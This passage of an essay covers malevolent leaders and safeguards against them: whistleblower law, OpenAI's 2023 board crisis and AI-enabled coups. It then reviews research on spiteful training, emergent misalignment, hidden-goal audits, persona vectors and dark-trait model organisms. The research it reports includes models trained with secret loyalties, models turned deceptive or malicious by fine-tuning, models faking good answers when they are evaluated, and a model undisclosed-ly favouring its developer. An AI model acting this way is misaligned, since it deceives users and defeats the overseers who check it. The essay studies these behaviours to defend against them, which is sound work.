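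A party can act on what its members see in private, without having to prove a crime or diagnose anyone. But this protection fails if the leader controls the careers of the people who could remove him. The Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in 1964 but never removed Stalin, who had used his post as general secretary to fill the party with his own appointees long before his colleagues had reason to fear for their lives. Party insiders can also be poor judges of character. The psychopathic managers Babiak studied impressed some of their superiors more than their subordinates.

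That supports the commenter's second proposal, to collect 360-degree feedback routinely as people rise in politics. A single round would miss most people who hide their malevolence, but repeated rounds might do better. If each round independently had a 20% chance of catching such a person and a 5% chance of wrongly stopping anyone else, five rounds would catch 67% of the people hiding their malevolence and wrongly stop 23% of innocent people. In practice the rounds would not be independent, because someone who has learned to charm one group of colleagues can probably charm the next.

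Other proposals on his list would limit every leader:

- a second chamber of parliament and a written constitution;
- independent central banks and regulators;
- more open decision-making and better channels for complaints and whistleblowers;
- limits on the use of emergency powers.

Germany in 1933 is an example of why emergency powers matter. On 28 February, the day after a fire in the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. Hitler had been chancellor for less than a month, and the decree remained in force until his regime fell.

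South Korea's constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of parliament demands it. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end it. He lifted it about six hours after declaring it, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The rule worked partly because many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Armed AI systems that obeyed the president might have kept the members out.

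The commenter also wanted to make dishonesty less useful, for example through better fact-checking. Another participant, who had run an experiment on fact-checking, doubted that voters cared much about what fact-checkers found. The commenter replied that the narcissistic politicians he had met worried about bad press, and that he was fairly sure this had discouraged them from some harmful decisions. In a field experiment that supports his view, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent American state legislators letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. The recipients were less likely than other legislators to be publicly caught in a falsehood. This deterrent depends on politicians fearing exposure, and a ruler who controls the press has much less reason to fear it.

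### Journalists and whistleblowers

Althaus came to prefer "down-to-earth" measures, including investigative journalism, prizes for whistleblowers, help with their legal costs, and workshops on dealing with people who have malevolent traits. He added that dealing with such people takes courage and social skill, which he thought many effective altruists lacked.

His example of valuable journalism was Kelsey Piper's reporting on OpenAI. In May 2024 she revealed in Vox that staff who left the company could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the provision and began releasing former staff from these agreements. The article removed an obstacle to criticism without needing to establish anything about anyone's personality.

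A reader doubted that journalism could achieve much when most people vote according to group loyalty. Althaus agreed that journalism would not solve the whole problem, but he argued that a few percent of voters decide many elections. He added that reporting probably matters most before a party has rallied around a candidate, when the party can most easily choose somebody else.

Journalists depend on insiders, who can face serious consequences for talking to them. Two former secretaries of state sat on the board of the blood-testing company Theranos, but it was a newspaper reporter, John Carreyrou, who revealed in 2015 that the company was running most of its tests on other firms' machines. Tyler Shultz, a former employee who had helped him, ran up more than $400,000 in legal bills, which his parents paid. Few employees have parents who can afford that, so a fund for legal costs might make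 a real difference.

AI staff now have some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the European Union, a general directive on whistleblowers now also applies to breaches of the AI Act:

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Protection began | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
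| Who has it | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Their employer or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances |
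| Anonymous reports | Large developers must provide a channel | Each country decides whether companies must accept them |

California also requires large developers to pass reports to their directors at least every three months, but not to any director accused in the report. This is useful when the chief executive is the problem. The European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

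The laws have gaps that weaken them as safeguards against malevolent people. California's act may not protect an engineer outside safety roles who discovers that someone has trained a model to secretly serve the chief executive. She would also have to connect the scheme to a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in certain ways. Older Californian laws would protect her if she reasonably believed the scheme was illegal. In Europe, the AI Act applies mainly to systems that companies put on the market or into use, so it may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

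Neither law provides payment for whistleblowers, but under American securities law they receive 10–30% of the money collected in large cases. A prize like the one Althaus suggested could offer AI staff a similar reward, though it would also attract false reports.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A whistleblower's report achieves little unless somebody can act on it. In most companies, that responsibility falls to the board of directors. OpenAI's board looked unusually strong because a nonprofit controlled the company, the directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

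On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse their decision, but the directors appointed a new interim chief executive instead. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

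The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

These events show that a legal right to dismiss someone can be of little use if the company's staff and investors can leave with him. The directors had no successor whom the staff would accept and no public explanation that might have persuaded them. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The events don't show whether the directors were right, or how a board would fare against a malevolent chief executive.

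The staff's revolt could also count as a safeguard, because it stopped four directors from making a decision that nearly everyone else at the company opposed. If the directors had been malevolent, most people would have welcomed the revolt.

AI could change this balance. If AI systems did most of a company's work, employees would have less power to save or resist a chief executive by threatening to leave. Whoever controlled the computers and models would win a dispute between the board and the chief executive. The board would be much stronger than OpenAI's was if it could lock a dismissed executive out of the systems, but an executive who could lock out the board would be almost impossible to remove.

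OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. Under an agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Like the old board's powers, these are substantial on paper but may prove weaker in practice.

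### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

"AI-Enabled Coups", the 2025 report by Davidson and others, proposes safeguards that do not depend on who is in charge. AI developers would make rules against helping anyone seize power and train their models to follow those rules. They would protect the models against tampering, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups so that no handful of people had exclusive access. Governments would supervise developers more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical work from several suppliers.

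AI developers have adopted some safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI's published rules have prohibited anyone from using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Employees and journalists can check the company's behaviour against a public rule. But the rule would not stop an executive from secretly training a version of the model without it, so outside checks matter more.

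Checking a model for secret loyalties is possible but difficult. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data. An outside inspector would therefore need that access, which the head of a company could refuse unless the law required it. Someone who built a secret loyalty into a model would also try much harder to hide it than these researchers did.

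The US government has partly tested buying AI from several suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. With several suppliers, one company's secretly loyal systems could not control everything. But when Anthropic refused in February 2026 to remove its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same uses, so this was not a clear case of a supplier giving way. It still shows that a company's refusal will not restrain a head of state for long if a competitor is willing to agree.

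Sharing powerful systems more widely also creates risks, because each additional group with access might misuse them or let someone steal them. A project with one careful owner would be safer against terrorists but more dangerous if the owner were malevolent. A compromise is to give courts, legislators and independent auditors access to systems strong enough to check the project, without publishing the models.

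All these safeguards are easier to introduce before anyone knows who will lead the first project to build transformative AI. Until then, almost everyone has an interest in limiting that person's power, but the leader's supporters will have much less interest in doing so once they know who it is.

### Whether screening is still needed

Unlike screening, safeguards also restrain fanatics without dark traits, decent managers who become overconfident, and leaders whom power has made worse. They involve no accusations, so they create no stigma and less risk of a witch hunt. A board can dismiss an executive for evading an audit without deciding whether he is a psychopath. *What is malevolence?* argues that one can remove people with dark traits from power and still treat them with compassion.

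The value of screening depends on how good the safeguards are. In the following example, with invented numbers, screening reduces the chance that a malevolent person leads a project from 20% to 4%. Strong safeguards reduce the chance that such a person then escapes control from 10% to 1%. The table gives the chance that both happen:

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 2% | 0.2% |
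| Screening | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Screening lowers the risk by 1.6 percentage points when safeguards are weak but by only 0.16 points when they are strong, which might not justify the intrusion and the wrongful rejections. In this example, strong safeguards alone reduce the risk more than screening alone, and screening requires a test that nobody has yet developed. Governments and companies that can't do both should probably start with strong safeguards.

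But the example assumes that safeguards stay strong whoever is in charge. Malevolent leaders are more likely than others to dismiss inspectors, bribe directors and invent emergencies, so safeguards may be weakest when people need them most. Diane, writing on the EA Forum, agrees that oversight, feedback and good incentives are important but doubts they would entirely protect an organisation from malevolent people. She is glad that others work on such measures but would like other approaches to get substantial support too.

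Safeguards also depend on the people who run them. An auditor who secretly shares the chief executive's aims is worse than no auditor, because everyone else will be less vigilant. Auditors, safety committee members and the engineers who can alter a model are appointed, do not write the rules for their own selection, and could be passed over for other qualified candidates. Background investigations would therefore be easier to introduce for them than tests would be for presidents.

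## Keeping malevolent traits out of AI systems and brain emulations

A malevolent person could do lasting harm by shaping an AI's values, even without running the project that builds it. In 2020 Althaus and Baumann proposed three precautions. Developers should choose non-malevolent people to supply the human judgement that trains a powerful AI. They should design training environments that reward cooperation and trustworthiness, not cruelty or threats. And if it becomes possible to copy human brains into software, the first people copied should be screened for malevolence. AI training has since changed so much that choosing the right individuals probably matters less than it seemed to, but researchers have learned a good deal about how something like cruelty can arise by accident.

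### Iterated distillation and amplification

Althaus and Baumann had in mind a scheme called iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It is meant for tasks that are too hard for a person to judge directly:

1. A person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones and gives each to a copy of the AI.
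2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question. This is amplification, because the person and the copies do better together than either would alone.
3. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly, which is distillation.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved AI.

With no outside measure of a good answer, the AI learns its goal from how the person splits questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues say this usually involves value judgements as well as facts. When deciding how a government should respond to protests, for example, one person might ask copies of the AI what the protesters want and what each concession would cost, while another might ask who leads the protesters and what those leaders fear most. The AI would learn to approach problems the way its trainer does.

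Repeating the process makes that person's influence very large. If the person uses two copies of the AI in every round, and the first version has no knowledge, then after *n* rounds the AI imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds that is 1,023 people, all with the same character, so none would object to something the others wanted. Althaus and Baumann noted that a jury or parliament could take the person's place, which would dilute the influence of one malevolent member.

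The 2018 experiments did not test whether values survive this process. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-written program, and the tasks were five artificial puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. As far as is publicly known, no leading developer trains its main models with the full scheme.

### Whose judgement trains current models

Developers keep many details secret, but the main stages of training in 2026 are well known. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and on comparisons in which people or other AI systems choose the better of two answers. They also give it many tasks that a computer can score, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Nobody in this process has the decisive role that one person could have in iterated amplification.

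Raters, the people who compare answers, each have limited influence. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them partly by testing how well they recognised harmful answers. If they had shared the work equally, one malevolent rater would have supplied about 2.5% of the judgements, and the others would have outweighed that person on most subjects. The danger is greater on a narrow subject where one person does most of the rating. *What is malevolence?* lists the effect of malevolent raters as an open question.

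It also raises the question of "sign flips", programming errors that reverse what training rewards. OpenAI researchers made one in 2019 while training a small language model overnight. Their raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so by morning the model was producing little else. A similar error in a much more capable system could produce an AI that works against people's well-being, even if every rater were kind.

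AI systems now do much of the judging of models' answers. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and an AI then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. It is 100 pages long, according to Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, in an interview with Qureshi (2026). OpenAI also trains models to reason about a published specification.

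Influence has therefore moved from raters to the employees who write these documents, choose the training tasks and decide which models to release. This group is small enough for thorough background investigations. Anyone can read the documents, so an employee could not easily write cruelty into them, but outsiders can't easily check whether a model's training followed them.

Models can also acquire values that nobody wrote down. In one experiment listed among the Center on Long-Term Risk's publications, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose that the company had influenced its answer. This bias shows how a developer's interests could affect a model without appearing in its constitution, though it is far from malevolence.

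### How training could produce spite

Althaus and Baumann based their concern about training environments on an analogy with evolution. Psychopathy and sadism probably survived in humans because they sometimes helped people reproduce, and similar behaviour might help an AI succeed in training. Althaus and Baumann worried particularly about AI systems that become capable by competing with one another. They cited a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters and use ramps without being taught to. Agents competing for scarce resources might learn to make threats in the same way.

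Three researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk worked this out in more detail in 2023. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hatred of a particular group. It excludes an AI that harms a rival only to get something else. They describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

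- Others give in to an agent that they expect to fight even at a loss, so a real desire to hurt opponents can pay.
- Hurting rivals raises an agent's chance of success if developers select whichever agent does best.
- An AI that imitates people may copy their vengefulness.
- An AI may learn a reasonable habit, such as punishing cheats, and apply it far too widely.

Selecting AI agents for outscoring their rivals can favor spite. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. If it does, it has 9 points and its rival has 7, so developers who keep the agent with more points will select the spiteful one. If they instead reward each agent for its own points, a spiteful agent only lowers its own reward.

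A tendency to punish excessively can also survive training if nothing triggers it. If every agent would punish a single betrayal forever, the threat deters them all, so the punishment never happens in training and doesn't hurt their performance. The agents might still carry it out after release, when somebody breaks a rule by accident.

Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others, scoring them on absolute rather than relative performance, and replacing games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Developers could also remove spiteful examples from human feedback and search for situations that provoke spite. Some of these changes would take little effort, but developers would need to know that the changes didn't make the AI less capable. They would also need a way to tell spite from justified deterrence, since even a well-meaning AI may sometimes have to punish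 an aggressor.

A less spiteful AI might get worse deals because opponents would no longer fear it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since opponents may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have already settled on a strategy. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to harm.

Macé and colleagues focused on preferences because an AI will generally try to preserve its own, so an early change might last even if developers lose control of the AI. But early on, it is also hardest to predict what the AI will want. If its goals depend on habits it forms early in training, developers would have to know which habits will turn into lasting goals. If its goals depend mainly on what training rewards, it may be enough to reward less harmful competition. The researchers did not know which was closer to the truth and were not confident that either approach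 would work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved from measuring such traits to studying how they arise. Its 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers sadism and punitiveness outside conflict. A persona here is a set of tendencies that go together, such as those of a helpful assistant or a villain. The agenda argues that if AI systems end up with the wrong goals, it is better for them to be indifferent to people than malicious.

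### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known experiment in this field, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, some of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

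Another AI scored each answer for how well it fitted human values and for whether it made sense, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the problem appears. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

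Evans, who worked on the study, thinks that training changes the character the model is playing. Human writing describes many people who are bad in several ways, but few who are kind and honest except when writing Python code, so a generally bad character is the more likely explanation of the training examples. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

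Later experiments found the effect with less obviously harmful training. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several:

- GPT-4.1 learned to cheat on harmless tasks, such as writing poems to a flawed scoring rule, and then fantasised about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.
- After training on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average.

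Evans also told Qureshi about an experiment that trained a model on 90 biographical facts about Hitler, such as his favourite soup or composer. None mentioned him by name or was enough to identify him by itself, but the model inferred whom they described, gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about expanding Germany. A developer who checked each fact separately for harmful content would have found none. *Knowingly Wrong*, a paper from November 2026, states in its subtitle that training models against their own beliefs can also induce misalignment.

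One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour during training and leave it out afterwards. If every training example includes an instruction to write insecure code, the instruction accounts for the code, so training puts less pressure on the model to take on a bad character. The method reduced emergent misalignment in several experiments.

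But remedies can hide the problem. Evans's team trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry. Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, because prompts that resemble the original instruction can bring the bad behaviour back. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a version that uses such instructions for only some of the training examples, which reduced this effect to about the level of a model trained on clean data. A tester who doesn't know what triggers the behaviour may still miss it, much as an examiner may miss a strategic psychopath.

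### Persona vectors and the newest follow-ups

Researchers can also look for malevolent-seeming traits inside a model. As it processes text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. In 2025 researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme had small models answer the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions not to be. They averaged the activations in each case and subtracted one average from the other:

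*v* = average when evil − average when not evil

The result, *v*, is a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations makes the model's answers more malicious, and subtracting it makes them less so. The researchers described "evil" as wanting to harm and manipulate people and make them suffer, out of malice and hatred, which is close to the strongest form of malevolence in humans. They made similar vectors for flattery and inventing facts.

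How much worse a model behaved after training correlated strongly with how far its activations had moved along the matching vector. Developers might therefore use the vectors to find suspicious data before training on it, as *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) explains. They can also add the evil vector during training and remove it afterwards, which is the idea behind the PC Gamer headline *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*. If the vector already makes the model malicious during training, the training is less likely to build that trait into the model itself.

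Nadaf found related structures in a 14-billion-parameter model before anyone had trained it to misbehave. Blocking them throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the unmodified model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the method does not yet prevent only the misalignment. Nadaf did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. His models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5–8.0%) as those trained on insecure code (1.8–5.2%). Intention may matter less in smaller models, or the original explanation may be incomplete.

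In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four other models. By strengthening single features associated with bad personas, they produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Training on artificial questions and answers reliably caused emergent misalignment, but training on human-written documents with the same content did not. Training on documents about cruelty may therefore affect a model less than training on examples of cruel answers.

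### Whether dark traits describe AI systems

Some researchers have given models the dark traits that psychologists measure in people. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained seven models to give the darkest possible answers to questionnaires on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The combined training set had only about 140 statements. They then used different tests:

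| Measure | Original models | After dark training |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism, out of 5 | 2.73 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy, out of 5 | 2.16 | 3.57 |
| Accepted harm with no sufficient benefit | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| Accepted harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 |

Lulla and colleagues compared these changes with tests of 318 people and concluded that the models closely mirrored human antisocial behaviour, but the resemblance is only partial. Whichever trait the researchers trained, the models' scores rose on all three traits and were highest on Machiavellianism, so the models did not clearly separate the traits. The comparison for narcissism is especially weak, because predictions of narcissism from the human data were no more accurate than guessing the average for everyone.

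Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed activations inside Llama 3.3 instead of retraining it. The model became more exploitative and callous but could still recognise other people's emotions, as many people with dark traits can. Its average score for dark behaviour rose from 1.38 to 2.15 out of 5. Deception did not change, and they suggest that exploitation and deception rely on separate mechanisms. But when they instead instructed the model to be Machiavellian, its behaviour score rose to 4.83 and its answers on the main deception test still did not change, so the test may be too insensitive to detect deception.

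Questionnaires are an even worse guide to models than to people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with people's ratings of the models' behaviour and found an average correlation of only 0.09. The questions were about habits specific to AI, such as refusing too often, so a poor fit with human questionnaires can't explain the result. Models also adjust their answers to the situation. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, told seven models that their answers would help decide whether they got a job at a psychological treatment centre. Most gave less dark answers than when told that nobody would judge them.

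Human concepts fit AI models in one respect, since bad traits often appear together in models, as they do in people. This could be because models learned from human writing, which contains many villains. If so, their traits may resemble those of fictional villains, who are often bad in every way, more than those of real people. A model can also switch characters because of a detail in the prompt, such as a mention of the sea, while a person's traits are fairly stable. Definitions based on what an AI tries to bring about, like the one for spite, are more useful than personality scores because they don't assume that the AI has a human mind.

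### A kind AI with a cruel owner

An AI with no wish to hurt anyone could still run a dictator's prisons if it obeyed every order, and that obedience would make permanent rule possible. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, a post on LessWrong, similarly expresses doubt that the future will be good just because some humans control the most powerful AI.

An AI could refuse cruel orders. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Claude also should not resist retraining or shutdown, because its own values might be wrong. An owner who controlled the training could therefore remove the refusals. The experiments on dark traits suggest that making a model crueller may take very little data, and a persona vector can be used to strengthen a trait as well as weaken it.

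Developers could build an AI that resisted retraining by a cruel owner, but it might also resist a good owner who was trying to correct a dangerous mistake. How much resistance is desirable depends on whether the owner or errors in the AI's values pose the greater danger. Until developers can check those values reliably, it is probably safer to let an AI refuse orders but not fight its owner, and to rely on other people to restrain the owner.

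### Screening people for brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would raise the problem of malevolent traits more directly, because an emulation would start with a particular person's traits. Althaus and Baumann drew on *The Age of Em* (2016), in which Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations. Hanson expects most of them to be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. If one of those people were malevolent, there could soon be millions or billions of copies with the same traits.

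Screening is more practical here than in politics because there would be few people to examine. If 1% of the population is malevolent and 300 people are chosen without regard to malevolence, the chance that at least one of them is malevolent is about 95%. Screening them with the hypothetical test from the earlier candidate-screening example, which catches 80% of malevolent people, lowers that chance to about 49%. This is a large improvement, but not enough if a single malevolent person could come to dominate.

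Emulation might allow better tests. Researchers could put a copy in a simulated position of power, let it believe that nobody was watching, and see what it did. They could repeat the test with fresh copies that had no memory of earlier tests. But they would have to create the emulation before testing it, and the tests might involve deceiving, imprisoning and deleting a conscious person.

Althaus and Baumann warned that the benefits of good initial choices might not last, because competition could later favour ruthless emulations. Whoever owned the technology might also refuse screening and copy themselves first. The proposal is not urgent, because scientists are still far from emulating a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not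 show how to make a working copy.

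## Genetic selection against dark traits

Althaus and Baumann argued that if people start using genetic enhancement, they should also use it to select against dark traits, though the two did not advocate enhancement itself. They aimed to make extreme cases rarer while barely changing the average, for example by not using embryos whose genetic scores for dark tetrad traits were above the 99th percentile.

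They worried most about projects to create people of extraordinary intelligence, who would probably hold far more than their share of powerful positions. In their view, the danger from extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefit. They listed four relevant techniques:

- **In vitro fertilisation (IVF)**, in which doctors create several embryos and parents choose among them.
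- **Gene editing**, which changes particular pieces of DNA.
- **Iterated embryo selection**, in which scientists choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos, repeating the process for several generations in the laboratory.
- **Genome synthesis**, which builds DNA from scratch.

Only IVF and gene editing were available in 2020. Althaus and Baumann took their forecasts from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who thought iterated selection was at least a decade away and gave a very loose estimate of 2030 to 2040 for genome synthesis.

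They wanted research on the genetics of dark traits to begin well before then. They suggested persuading the DNA-testing company 23andMe, which had over 10 million customers, to offer personality tests for these traits, and persuading sperm banks to test donors and display the results prominently. But they also thought that publicly advocating genetic selection would probably be premature. This is hard to reconcile with the sperm bank proposal, because a bank that displayed donors' psychopathy scores would be promoting genetic selection to all its customers.

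### Evidence from twins

Heritability is the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, a simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

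In 2008 Philip Vernon and colleagues estimated the heritability of psychopathy at 64%, narcissism at 59% and Machiavellianism at 31%. Such figures are imprecise because twin studies of dark traits have been small. *A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality* (Campbell, Schermer and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up from the same research group, had 154 identical and 82 fraternal pairs. With that many twins, the estimate for a trait whose true heritability was 50% could easily fall below 30% or above 70%.

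Studies of ordinary personality traits are much larger. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) report in *Personality Genomics* that the heritability of these traits is typically 30–60%, and that growing up in the same home usually doesn't make people more alike. Althaus and Baumann concluded that genetic selection would offer unusual leverage over personality, since the other influences seem mostly unsystematic. But heritability describes differences between people under present conditions, so it doesn't show how much everyone's traits would change if, for example, their country became less corrupt.

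Total heritability also overstates what embryo selection can achieve. Some genetic effects are additive: each copy of a DNA variant raises or lowers a trait by the same amount, whatever other variants a person has. Others depend on particular combinations of variants, which parents rarely pass on intact. Fraternal twins share half of the additive effects but a smaller fraction of the non-additive ones. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.2 between fraternal twins. If the non-additive effects come only from pairs of variants at the same place in the DNA, additive effects account for 30% of the differences between people and non-additive effects for 20%. Schwaba and colleagues report that identical twins are often more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins, which fits this pattern. The same pattern could arise if fraternal twins exaggerate their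 differences on questionnaires.

### What DNA can predict

To predict a trait from DNA, researchers first run a genome-wide association study. They compare hundreds of thousands of people at many places where DNA commonly varies, and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the trait. They can then add up the effects of an embryo's variants to get a polygenic score:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

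Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant the embryo has (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is its estimated effect.

Early results were discouraging. *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, a 2015 study of about 4,900 people, found that common variants explained almost none of the differences in agreeableness or conscientiousness. The standard error was eight percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

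Much larger studies have since found links between genetic variants and personality. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), by Schwaba and many others, combined data from 46 groups, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each Big Five trait, and found 1,260 variants associated with personality. Common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the differences in each trait, or 9.3–13.3% when the study used questionnaires of typical reliability. The gap between these figures and the twin estimates probably comes from rare variants, non-additive effects and errors in measuring personality.

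Actual scores predict less than this because researchers still have only rough estimates of each variant's effect. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, a 2024 study of up to 682,688 people, tested its scores on 4,532 others. The scores explained 1% of the differences in conscientiousness and 3% in agreeableness (correlations of 0.10 and 0.17). Juan Ordoñana, a psychologist at the University of Murcia, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Genetic variants linked to human personality have been identified* that such scores were interesting for research but had little practical relevance. He thought proposing direct real-world uses for the 2026 findings would be a mistake.

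As far as is publicly known, nobody has done a genetic study of similar size on the dark tetrad itself. Low agreeableness is the nearest substitute, since Campbell and colleagues note that it is associated with all three dark triad traits. But many disagreeable people are merely argumentative, so a genetic score for agreeableness would predict malevolence less well than it predicts agreeableness. A reasonable guess for its correlation with malevolence is 0.1. The genetics of agreeableness also differ more between countries, age groups and questionnaires than those of the other four Big Five traits.

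Researchers can predict rule-breaking better. In 2021 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues combined data on about 1.5 million people to study "externalizing", a tendency toward poor self-control. Their genetic score explained about 10% of the differences in this tendency, a correlation of roughly 0.3. Schwaba and colleagues describe a test in which people with higher scores were more likely to have used illegal drugs, lost a job or been arrested.

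But this score targets the wrong people. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues built it from seven measures, including smoking, cannabis use and willingness to take risks, and none of them measured cruelty. A patient, callous person might well have a low score. The score also partly reflects differences between families, so it should predict less well when parents compare embryos that would all grow up in the same home. This is less of a problem for the Big Five scores, which predict personality differences between siblings about as well as those between strangers.

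A 2022 study of 85,359 people by Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with antisocial behaviour tended to go with lower intelligence (a genetic correlation of −0.40). Projects that select for intelligence might therefore reduce antisocial behaviour slightly, even if nobody intended it. This is only mildly reassuring, because clever people may simply be less impulsive or better at avoiding trouble.

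### The arithmetic of choosing embryos

Suppose parents have ten embryos and choose the one with the lowest score for a dark trait. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Siblings vary less than strangers because they have the same parents, so the standard deviation of their scores is only about 0.71 times that of the whole population. If the score has a correlation of *r* with the trait, the expected reduction in standard deviations is

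1.54 × *r* × 0.71.

The table compares this method with Althaus and Baumann's suggested cut-off, which excludes only embryos with scores in the top 1% of the population. "Extreme" people are those whose level of the trait itself would put them in the top 1% of a population without selection.

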